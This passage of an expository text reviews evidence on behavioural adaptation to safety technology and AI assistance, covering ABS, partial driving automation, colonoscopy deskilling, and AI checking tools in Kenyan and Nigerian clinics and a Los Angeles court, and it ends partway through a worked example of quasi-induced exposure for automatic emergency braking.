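People may also change how they act before a system corrects them. When a driver brakes hard enough to lock the wheels, antilock brakes (ABS) briefly release the pressure so that the driver can still steer. A driver who knows this may decide to drive faster or follow more closely. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation, or risk compensation when it offsets some of the safety gain.

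The size of the effect can be written as

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change,

where f measures the users' reaction. If drivers do not change, f is 0 and the device works as engineers predicted. If f is −0.5, they give back half the gain, and if it is −1, they give back all of it. The strongest version of the idea, Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, holds that people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they are back at that level. Unless a device changes the risk that people are willing to take, f should therefore be −1 in the long run.

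In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested this prediction on Munich taxi drivers when few cars had ABS. They randomly assigned drivers to cabs with or without it, so careful drivers could not choose the safer cars. They collected accident data for 1981–83 and studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985–86.

Drivers with and without ABS had about the same overall accident rate, but different types of accident. Observers who rode as passengers found that the drivers with ABS took bends more sharply, kept to their lane less precisely and had more conflicts with other traffic. The study identified six mechanisms of compensation, including inattention caused by feeling safer.

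Supporters of risk homeostasis took this as strong confirmation, but the cabs' 747 accidents are too few for that. If the two groups drove equal distances, chance alone could make their accident rates differ by about 14 per cent in either direction. An earlier analysis of German crashes had predicted that ABS in every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent. The taxi study could easily have missed a benefit of that size, so its accident data are compatible with complete compensation, partial compensation or none. The observations of driving are better evidence that these drivers did adapt.

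### Replies to the taxi study

NHTSA looked for the same adaptation among ordinary American drivers in the 1990s, after crash data seemed to show more single-vehicle crashes in cars with ABS. In one experiment, NHTSA lent people six instrumented cars for two months each, with ABS working in one month and conventional brakes in the other. The type of brakes had no significant effect on any measure of their driving. In another study, NHTSA measured the speeds of passing cars and again found no sign of adaptation. Its researchers concluded that adaptation could not explain the additional single-vehicle crashes.

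That conclusion is too firm, because six cars provide little data and speed is only one way of taking more risk. A driver who keeps to the same speed but pays less attention, as some Munich drivers apparently did, would look unchanged from the roadside. Taxi drivers also brake hard more often than most people and have more opportunity to learn what ABS does.

A second study of taxi drivers supports the idea that drivers adapt to what they can feel. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) compared antilock brakes, which drivers notice whenever they brake hard, with airbags, which they don't notice until a crash. Drivers with antilock brakes followed the car ahead more closely than those without them, while airbags made no such difference. But the drivers were not assigned their cars at random, so those who liked to follow closely may have preferred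 cars with antilock brakes.

Disappointing accident figures can have other causes. In a British study, TRL found more accidents among older men and women in cars with ABS, even among those who understood the system. TRL suggested that younger men might be better able to press the brake pedal hard enough. The American barricade test of brake assist makes this plausible, since most of the driver​s who stopped had not braked hard enough to activate ABS.

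ABS also reduced some kinds of crash, which we would not expect if drivers compensated completely. In early American data, NHTSA found that cars with ABS had 24 per cent fewer fatal and 14 per cent fewer non-fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads, though the results for all crashes were mixed. It seems more reasonable to measure f for each device and group of users than to assume that it is always 0 or −1.

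### A month with partial automation

Drivers have much more to adapt to when they are supposed to supervise a car that steers, brakes and accelerates by itself. In a study published in 2020, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab followed 20 volunteers for a month. Ten drove a Volvo that could control its speed and stay centred in its lane, and ten drove a Range Rover that could control only its speed.

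At first, the Volvo drivers behaved much as they did without assistance. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengaging while the system was on, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were also 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. A short test with new users would have missed most of this change. With only ten drivers, the exact ratios are uncertain, but the increase is plausible because supervising a car that rarely needs help is dull.

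Cars have reminders to correct this inattention, but drivers adapt to those too. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot over a month and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles. Over time, they got better at responding before the warnings escalated. This does not show that they were paying more attention, because a driver can keep a hand on the wheel without watching the road.

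### Colonoscopy without the AI

Supervising a machine may also weaken the skills a person needs when the machine is absent. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, they raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, by 8.1 percentage points.

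Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced it in late 2021. The centres introduced the AI as part of a trial in which the equipment switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

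The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop was not due to beginners failing to learn. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI makes doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when an AI helped them.

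The loss may have been confined to less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These results do not show a serious effect, but there were too few cases to rule one out.

### Why before and after is not enough

A difference between two periods reflects everything that changed between them, not only the AI. In Poland, the national screening programme stopped on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching.

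The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex, and the odds of detection were still 31 per cent lower after the introduction of AI. But they could adjust only for recorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations for the decline.

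The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3 per cent, below the 28.4 per cent that the doctors had achieved before they had any AI. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, one would expect the AI to make up for at least most of it. A change in patients or workload would lower the rates both with and without AI, and both were lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already weakened the doctors in the unaided group. The Polish data fit either explanation, and the gap of 2.9 points between aided and unaided examinations could itself be due to chance.

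Centres that never received the AI would have helped to separate these explanations. Without them, nobody knows how much the Polish detection rate would have fallen anyway. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an American study that did have control centres. At veterans' hospitals with the AI, the detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent, a gain of 4.2 points. At control hospitals, it fell by 0.7 points over the same period, so the gain relative to the controls was 4.9 points. The study measured the benefit of having AI available, not the doctors' unaided skill, but a study of unaided skill could use the same method.

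### Attempts to find the same loss

Two other groups have looked for a loss of skill in colonoscopy, and neither found one.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| When doctors worked unaided | On days when the AI was off | After the AI had been removed | In rooms without the AI |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 7 inexperienced, 6 experienced | High and low detectors at one hospital |
| What they had to find | An adenoma | A polyp of at least 5 mm | An adenoma |
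| Change in unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | No decline |

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9 per cent of examinations before, 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment, only the gain during the AI period was statistically significant. The rates for experienced doctors were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. Their confidence interval runs from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of detection to a 12 per cent rise, which excludes a fall as large as the 31 per cent in Poland.

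Both studies may still be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The studies also used different measures, and the Norwegian one would not have detected a decline in spotting adenomas smaller than 5 mm.

The Norwegian study also compares one period with another, so improvement through practice could hide a loss of skill. On average, inexperienced doctors were 6.8 months past their first colonoscopy in the study when they performed unaided examinations before the AI period, and 23.8 months past it when they performed them afterward. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations in the final period.

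*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, studied a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half its colonoscopy rooms. From 2021 to 2023, doctors worked both with and without it, as in Poland, and the researchers analysed 4,712 patients after matching the two groups. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had a high detection rate before the AI arrived still had one when working without it, and the weaker doctors' rate did not change significantly.

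In Japan, doctors working without the AI found invasive cancers in 1.8 per cent of patients, compared with 0.7 per cent for doctors using it. *Reply to Henry and East* attributes this to unmeasured differences between the patients, since the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, large enough that doctors should not need AI to see them. That is probably correct, but it also means that the matching had not made the two groups fully comparable. The reply adds that studies of deskilling have differed too much in length, population and method for firm conclusions.

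Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy for it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. Half the doctors would use AI for several months while the other half worked without it. Both groups would then perform unaided examinations over the same weeks before swapping roles. A trial would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and more in practice because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

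## Trials of AI that checks people's work

Penda Health, a chain of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check its clinicians' notes while the patient is still there. Most patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor after three years of study and a one-year internship. The system, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and then shows a green, yellow or red signal. Researchers can use it to study whether correcting professionals at work leaves the people they serve better off, which short laboratory experiments cannot measure.

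### From a button to a background check

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, worked only on request. Clinicians had to press a button and choose one of four prompts, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o and colleagues, 2026). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure, 47 per cent of consultations between July and September 2024, though use was rising. A tool that works only on request also misses errors made by clinicians who are confident they are right, because they have no reason to press the button.

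Penda therefore rebuilt the system in January 2025 to run in the background. Whenever a clinician fills in one of the record's main fields (complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the model everything written so far. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
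- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a threat to the patient's safety. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can then leave the plan as it is.

Penda's developers first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. For the same reason, Penda chose a fast model over slower ones that reason at greater length.

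It took Penda several attempts to set the threshold for a red alert, which it did by giving the model examples of each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, always warranted a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history did too at first, but Penda relaxed that rule because clinicians would have had to change their whole way of taking notes to avoid the alerts. For a time, a software fault meant that acknowledging one red alert set off another check of a half-finished note, which often produced another red alert. Penda added the green tick later because, without it, clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was coming.

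Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the system worked as intended. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The system displayed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says that about half of the system's recommendations are not much help.

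### Fewer errors in 2025

Korom and colleagues studied the new version from January to April 2025, in nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, the software ran the same checks without showing them the results.

In the first weeks, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda fixed some technical faults, appointed an enthusiastic colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The rate then fell to about 20 per cent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40 per cent among those who could not.

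To count errors, 108 physicians read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table gives the results from March onwards, after the coaching began.

| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool |
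|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22–41) | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% (1–19) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18) | 57% | 49% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. They imply that the panel found an error in about half of all treatment plans even with the tool. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the unusually high error rates and the non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit.

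The physicians also disagreed considerably about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This undermines the result less than it might seem to, because when raters don't know which group each visit belongs to, random disagreement tends to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

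A more serious problem is that the panel saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote about 600 characters per visit and the others about 490. A clinician who asks about a cough but doesn't write down the answer appears to have made an error, which a reminder to write it down would appear to fix. History-taking, where this is most likely, also showed the largest improvement. Better records probably account for some of the improvement, but they cannot account for all of it, since the panel also found fewer inappropriate medicines in the tool group.

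Language models that graded the same kind of notes measured a larger improvement than the physicians did. GPT-4.1 found 22 per cent fewer treatment errors, while the physicians found 13 per cent fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians who write notes for one language model to check may end up writing notes that another language model rates highly.

The colours helped to predict treatment errors, which the panel found in 68 per cent of visits where the last signal was red, 54 per cent where it was yellow and 34 per cent where it was green. A clinician who took green as a guarantee would still miss many errors. The colours did not help to predict errors in tests, where the rates were 29, 33 and 31 per cent respectively.

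### Patients and funders in the 2025 study

Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the tool group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40 per cent of patients. Patients' behaviour is also an uncertain measure of the quality of care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 per cent) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3 per cent), perhaps because they had received the medicine they came for.

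Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including two about deaths in which the software had detected the danger without changing the care. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. The system was running silently during the visit and produced red alerts that recommended a closer examination. An infant with low oxygen levels died in the tool group. The system had recommended oxygen in several red alerts, but at that early stage it did not display them reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

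Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it, so a clinic would need about a quarter more clinician time to see the same number of patients.

Ten of the study's 18 authors worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the panel's physicians and took part in the analysis. Hiding the groups from the panel protects against the most obvious bias, but people with an interest in the result still chose what to measure and how to present it.

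### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, most of them from outside both companies, then ran a formal trial at the 16 clinics from April to July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomised the officers rather than the patients because an officer who has seen an alert for one patient may remember it when treating the next.

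The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered some other harm, such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians from a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

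Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95 per cent confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) ranges from a 45 per cent fall in the odds to an 8 per cent rise.

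Results were slightly worse with the tool in the raw figures but better after adjustment. One likely reason is that the clinics contributed different shares of patients to the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the other, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to get worse, the raw comparison is unfair and should be adjusted. Still, the benefit appears only after adjustment and even then is not statistically significant, so it is a weak basis for recommending the tool.

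The ratings of notes again looked much better than the outcomes. In 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had 74 per cent higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and 71 per cent higher odds for their treatment plan. But the officers could copy the model's suggestions straight into the record, so the panel may partly have been rating the model's writing.

The tool hardly changed specific decisions, which, unlike ratings, can't be improved by good writing alone. Among patients with a fever, 42 per cent in the tool group and 46 per cent in the other group received correct antibiotic treatment, which includes getting none when none was needed. Malaria prescriptions and diagnoses of high blood pressure or malnutrition didn't differ significantly either. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they are weaker evidence against a benefit than the ratings seem to be for one.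 Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

The trial did not confirm the earlier study's finding that visits took longer with the tool, since the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. It was also more independent of the tool's makers. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. However, OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda.

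The University of Birmingham, one of the institutions involved, titled its news release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The headline fairly describes how the panel rated the notes, but a reader could easily conclude from it that patients did better.

### A benefit too small to see

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Few medical interventions halve the failure rate, and the 2025 study gave no reason to expect that this one would.

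If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 12.7 per cent of failures, the same share as it did of treatment errors in 2025, the failure rate would fall from 2.0 to about 1.75 per cent. This rough estimate overstates the tool's likely benefit, because treatment also fails for reasons that a clinician cannot control.

A trial would need about 134,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall, based on this trial's allowance for similarity between patients of the same officer. This trial had 9,347 patients in its main analysis, which gave it about an 11 per cent chance. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

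The trial could not have detected a modest benefit, and its result is about what we would expect with or without one. The result does make it unlikely that the tool halves treatment failure. The estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, which is reassuring about common harms but not about rare ones. The tool group had 14 deaths or hospital admissions and the other group had 17, too few to compare.

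In 2025, the panel found a treatment error in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool, while treatment failed for 2 per cent of the trial's patients without it. Even if errors caused every failure, only about one error in 28 would have led to a failure within two weeks. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough get better whatever the clinician writes. Reducing errors by an eighth can therefore be a real achievement and still make almost no visible difference to patients' health within two weeks.

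Earlier use of the tool by the control group may also have biased the result. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, at the same clinics, so many officers in the control group had probably already used some version of AI Consult. Korom and colleagues found signs that clinicians learn from it. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent in the group with the tool and stayed at 45 to 50 per cent in the group without it. If officers in the trial's control group had already learned from the tool, the trial would understate its effect on new users. If using the tool had instead weakened their unaided skill, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists, the trial would overstate that effect.

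### Harmful and helpful advice

A checking system can help only if people accept its good advice more readily than its bad advice. In the trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and rated 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice completely in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. It seems this was mostly because they had not fully followed good advice.

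The safety study in *Nature Health*, which covered the older version with the button, found that clinicians were more than twice as likely to adopt potentially harmful advice as helpful advice. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had asked for a full consultation. They judged 115 of the model's responses (7.8 per cent) potentially harmful, most often because the model recommended an inappropriate medicine or left out an important possible diagnosis. Clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of these (58 per cent) but acted on only 22 per cent of the beneficial advice. They still used helpful advice in more cases than harmful advice, 118 compared with 67.

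Part of this apparent automation bias may simply be clinicians leaving their plans unchanged. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the 37 responses that reviewers had classed as major safety concerns. In many of them, the model had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, such as an incorrect test. A clinician who does nothing counts as adopting that advice, but adopting helpful advice requires changing the plan, often with a patient waiting. If clinicians mostly leave their plans alone, they will appear to adopt harmful advice more often than helpful advice, even when nobody is being credulous.

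If clinicians are credulous, the system should encourage them to check its advice. If they are reluctant to change their plans, it should make good advice easier to act on and, above all, avoid approving mistakes. Approving a mistake is worse than giving no advice, because it makes the clinician more confident. When the AI and the clinician make the same mistake, it is the medical version of the shared errors that Byun and Wilder studied in forecasts.

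Some of the model's own errors came from a lack of local context. It read "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition", and it called an oxygen level of 95 per cent abnormal, although this is expected at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Such inventions and misreadings appeared in only 3.4 per cent of responses, but clinicians told other researchers that badly adapted advice made them trust the tool less. The study had no control group, and one reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, so the exact rates are uncertain.

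### Physicians who had seen the same patients

The Kenyan panels could judge only what the clinicians had written down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, avoided this problem in a study of 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each visit had five steps:

1. A community health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan, but did not treat the patient.
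2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it or left it alone.
3. A physician examined the same patient from the beginning, without seeing either plan, and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.
5. The physician graded the health worker's two plans without being told which one came after the model's comments.

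The health workers said the model had helped them provide better care in 95 per cent of cases and reported an error by the model in 0.5 per cent. After reading its comments, they changed the prescription in 54 per cent of plans, the diagnosis in 41 per cent and the tests in 33 per cent.

The physicians saw hardly any improvement. They found something inappropriate in 64 per cent of the original plans, and the model's help reduced this by 0.9 percentage points, give or take about 3 points. It reduced the share of plans with a missing medicine by 2.5 points and the share with missing instructions by 2.2 points, but increased the number of useless tests by about a quarter. Unlike the Kenyan trial, this study was precise enough to be informative. Its results make it unlikely that the share of plans with any error fell by more than about 4 points, whereas the Kenyan panel found improvements of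 5.5 points for diagnosis and 7.2 for treatment. The comparison is rough because the tools, the workers and the definitions of error all differed.

The laboratory results were no better. The revised plans dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saves money, and one that would have been positive. In that case, the model's feedback was to confirm a positive test before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The revised plans also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one test in each group was positive. Random testing of patients with symptoms would have found about three cases of anaemia. The model's help did not make treatment significantly more likely to match the test results.

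Laboratory tests are a useful second standard because on-site physicians make errors too. About 11 per cent of the adults screened for anaemia had an abnormal result, and the physicians had failed to order a test for nearly all of them.

### Why readers of the notes disagreed

Abaluck and colleagues also asked three academic physicians to grade the plans of 59 of these patients from the written records, as the Kenyan panels had done. The academics found errors in 63 per cent of the original plans, and the error rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found a drop of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

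Chance may explain part of this gap, because there were so few patients and they were chosen for the on-site physicians' extreme ratings. But the gap also has a plausible medical cause, since many of the disagreements seem to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to treat it, and the academics valued this more than the on-site physicians did. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians, who had talked to the patients, may have doubted that the patients would keep taking the medicine.

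The health workers were poor at telling the model's good advice from its bad advice. The model made about 3.8 recommendations per patient, of which 53 per cent would have brought the plan closer to the on-site physician's and 35 per cent would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about 37 per cent of the first kind and 34 per cent of the second. The difference was in the right direction, unlike in the Kenyan safety study, but they did barely better than if they had chosen at random. Another language model, GPT-5, classified the recommendations, so these figures depend on how accurately it did so.

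To test whether the model failed because the health workers had recorded too little, the researchers gave it the physicians' own observations of each patient together with the health workers' plans. Its advice about laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Better notes would therefore solve only part of the problem.

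### Checking court papers

Errors are easier to define in law, at least when a statute lists what a document must contain. If someone sued over a debt does not respond, the company suing them can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt-collection cases, so usually nobody points out defects in the company's papers. The court's attorneys check as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and have about four minutes for each, though the files average 55 pages.

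Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases that the court had approved. In 4 per cent, a defect such as a debt too old to sue over should have prevented the judgment, and in 10 per cent the court should have reduced the amount. Another 32 per cent figure covers cases with a different type of error, which the company that sued should have corrected before judgment. The 4 per cent figure is rough because it rests on only seven or eight cases, but it would mean more than a thousand wrongful judgments a year.

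The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant that checks each legal requirement separately. It recommends whether to accept the evidence and highlights the relevant passage or table in the original file. When the evidence is inadequate, it flags the requirement for a person to examine. The highlighting is meant to guard against automation bias. The researchers cite experiments in which people accepted more wrong answers when an AI explained its reasoning, and fewer when it gave them evidence they could check themselves.

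In a controlled experiment with 66 law students, those with an AI assistant were on average 6.0 per cent more accurate per requirement and 25.9 per cent faster than those without it. On requirements that demanded a long search through the documents, they had up to 62 per cent fewer errors and took up to 34 per cent less time. The 62 per cent is the best result among several requirements, so the average is a better guide to what a court could expect overall. Larger gains on long searches make sense, because an assistant that finds the right page spares a hurried reader the search, where they are most likely to give up.

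The correct answers also came from trained law students. Three of them independently reviewed each case, spending about 14 minutes on it, and the majority view counted as correct. They found no defects in any of the 188 cases for two of the seven requirements. For those two, the data can show whether the assistant misleads people into seeing a defect, but not whether it helps them catch one.

Worledge and colleagues regard the experiment as a conservative test because the students had more time than court staff and so needed less help. It is reasonable to expect that staff would be less accurate than the students without the assistant. But staff with four minutes per case may also check fewer of the highlighted passages, and the assistant's benefit depends on people catching its mistakes.

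### Warning one second ahead

AI Consult and the court assistant check work that is already written. *TRAFA* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that warns people before they complete a mistake. It watches a person stack seven coloured toy blocks in a set order. The person sees the order on a screen for one second and then has to remember it, so errors are common and are mostly memory lapses.

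An overhead camera records the blocks and the person's hands 15 times a second. The system uses the last second of movement and the positions of the blocks to predict where the hands will be over the next second. It warns the person if their hands are about to enter the building area and the block they last touched is not the next one in the order. A screen flashes red and shows the right colour, or a voice names it. People need about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to respond to what they see, so a prediction one second ahead leaves time to stop.

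Only placing a wrong block counts as an error. People can pick up a wrong block, look at it and put it down again without a warning, unless their hand seems to be heading for the building area. Designers often have to distinguish exploration from error, and this system does so by waiting until the person's movement shows what they intend to do.

Twenty people tried the system with early warnings, warnings after the mistake and no warnings. Mokhtar and colleagues report that early warnings made people more accurate and efficient than late ones. The number of warnings stayed about the same, so the gain came from better timing rather than more interruptions. This fits Penda's experience with alerts that arrived after the clinician had spoken to the patient.

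The task is far easier for a machine to check than most real work, because there is only one correct order and the system is given it in advance. A factory with a fixed assembly sequence may come close to this. A surgeon or a mechanic may have several acceptable next steps, and the system would need a complete list of them before it could mark a movement as wrong.

### What counted as an error

These studies use "error" for very different things, so their percentages are not comparable.

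| Study | What counted as an error | Who or what judged it | Outcome for the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, AI Consult in 2025 | A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 for part of a visit | Physicians reading the notes | Patients' own reports, with no significant difference |
| Agweyu and colleagues, randomised trial | Treatment failure within 14 days, with the quality of notes as a secondary measure | Kenyan family physicians | Measured, with no significant difference |
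| Agweyu and colleagues, safety study | Potentially harmful advice, or a risk left in the final notes | Kenyan physicians reading the notes | Follow-up found no harm from the advice, but there was no control group |
| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | An inappropriate plan, or one at odds with a laboratory test | The physician who examined the patient, and the tests | Not measured, because the physician treated everyone |
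| Worledge and colleagues, court papers | A wrong decision about a legal requirement | The majority of three trained law students | Not measured, because the cases were already closed |
| Mokhtar and colleagues, toy blocks | A block of the wrong colour in the building area | The known order of the blocks | The finished stack is the outcome |

In medicine, AI checking appears to help most when judged by people who read the notes, less when judged by physicians who saw the patient, and least, or not detectably, when measured by laboratory results and patients' health. Part of this pattern is statistical, because detecting a change in rare outcomes takes far more patients than detecting a change in common errors. But the Nigerian physicians and the academics graded the same plans, so sample size alone cannot explain their disagreement. People who read the notes probably reward thorough writing,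 and may also count errors that would never have hurt anyone.

Outside medicine, the gap between reducing errors and improving outcomes is narrower. A misplaced block is itself the bad outcome, and a court should not enter a judgment on a debt that is too old to sue over, regardless of how the defendant's life turns out. Designers of systems for tasks like these can reasonably treat fewer errors as success, provided that the standard of correctness is sound.

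In clinics, the management of high blood pressure might be a better test of an AI tool than treatment failure within two weeks. High blood pressure is common, a nurse can measure it with a cuff, and errors in managing it cause harm over years, which neither a 14-day follow-up nor a malaria test can detect. In the Kenyan trial, however, officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7 per cent of the relevant patients, compared with 5.5 per cent for those without it. Among those newly diagnosed, 17 per cent started treatment in the tool group and 24 per cent in the other. These early results are not encouraging, though both differences could be due to chance.

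## Crash statistics and records of systems in use

Millions of cars now have automatic emergency braking (AEB), so researchers can count real crashes instead of predicting them. But unlike the checking tool in the Kenyan trial, these cars were not assigned at random. Cars with AEB are newer on average, and their owners may drive further or more carefully. A simple comparison of crashes per car would mix the effects of these differences with the effect of the brakes.

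### Quasi-induced exposure

Researchers seldom know how far each car has travelled. The quasi-induced exposure method avoids this problem by comparing crashes that the system should prevent with control crashes that it cannot affect. For AEB, the first kind are crashes in which the car runs into the back of another, and the control crashes are those in which another car hits it from behind. Being hit from behind depends mostly on the driver behind, so it gives a rough measure of how much time a car spends in traffic.

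Suppose that police records contain these crashes:

| | Car strikes another from behind | Another car strikes it from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without AEB | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| Cars with AEB | 100 | 100 | 1 |

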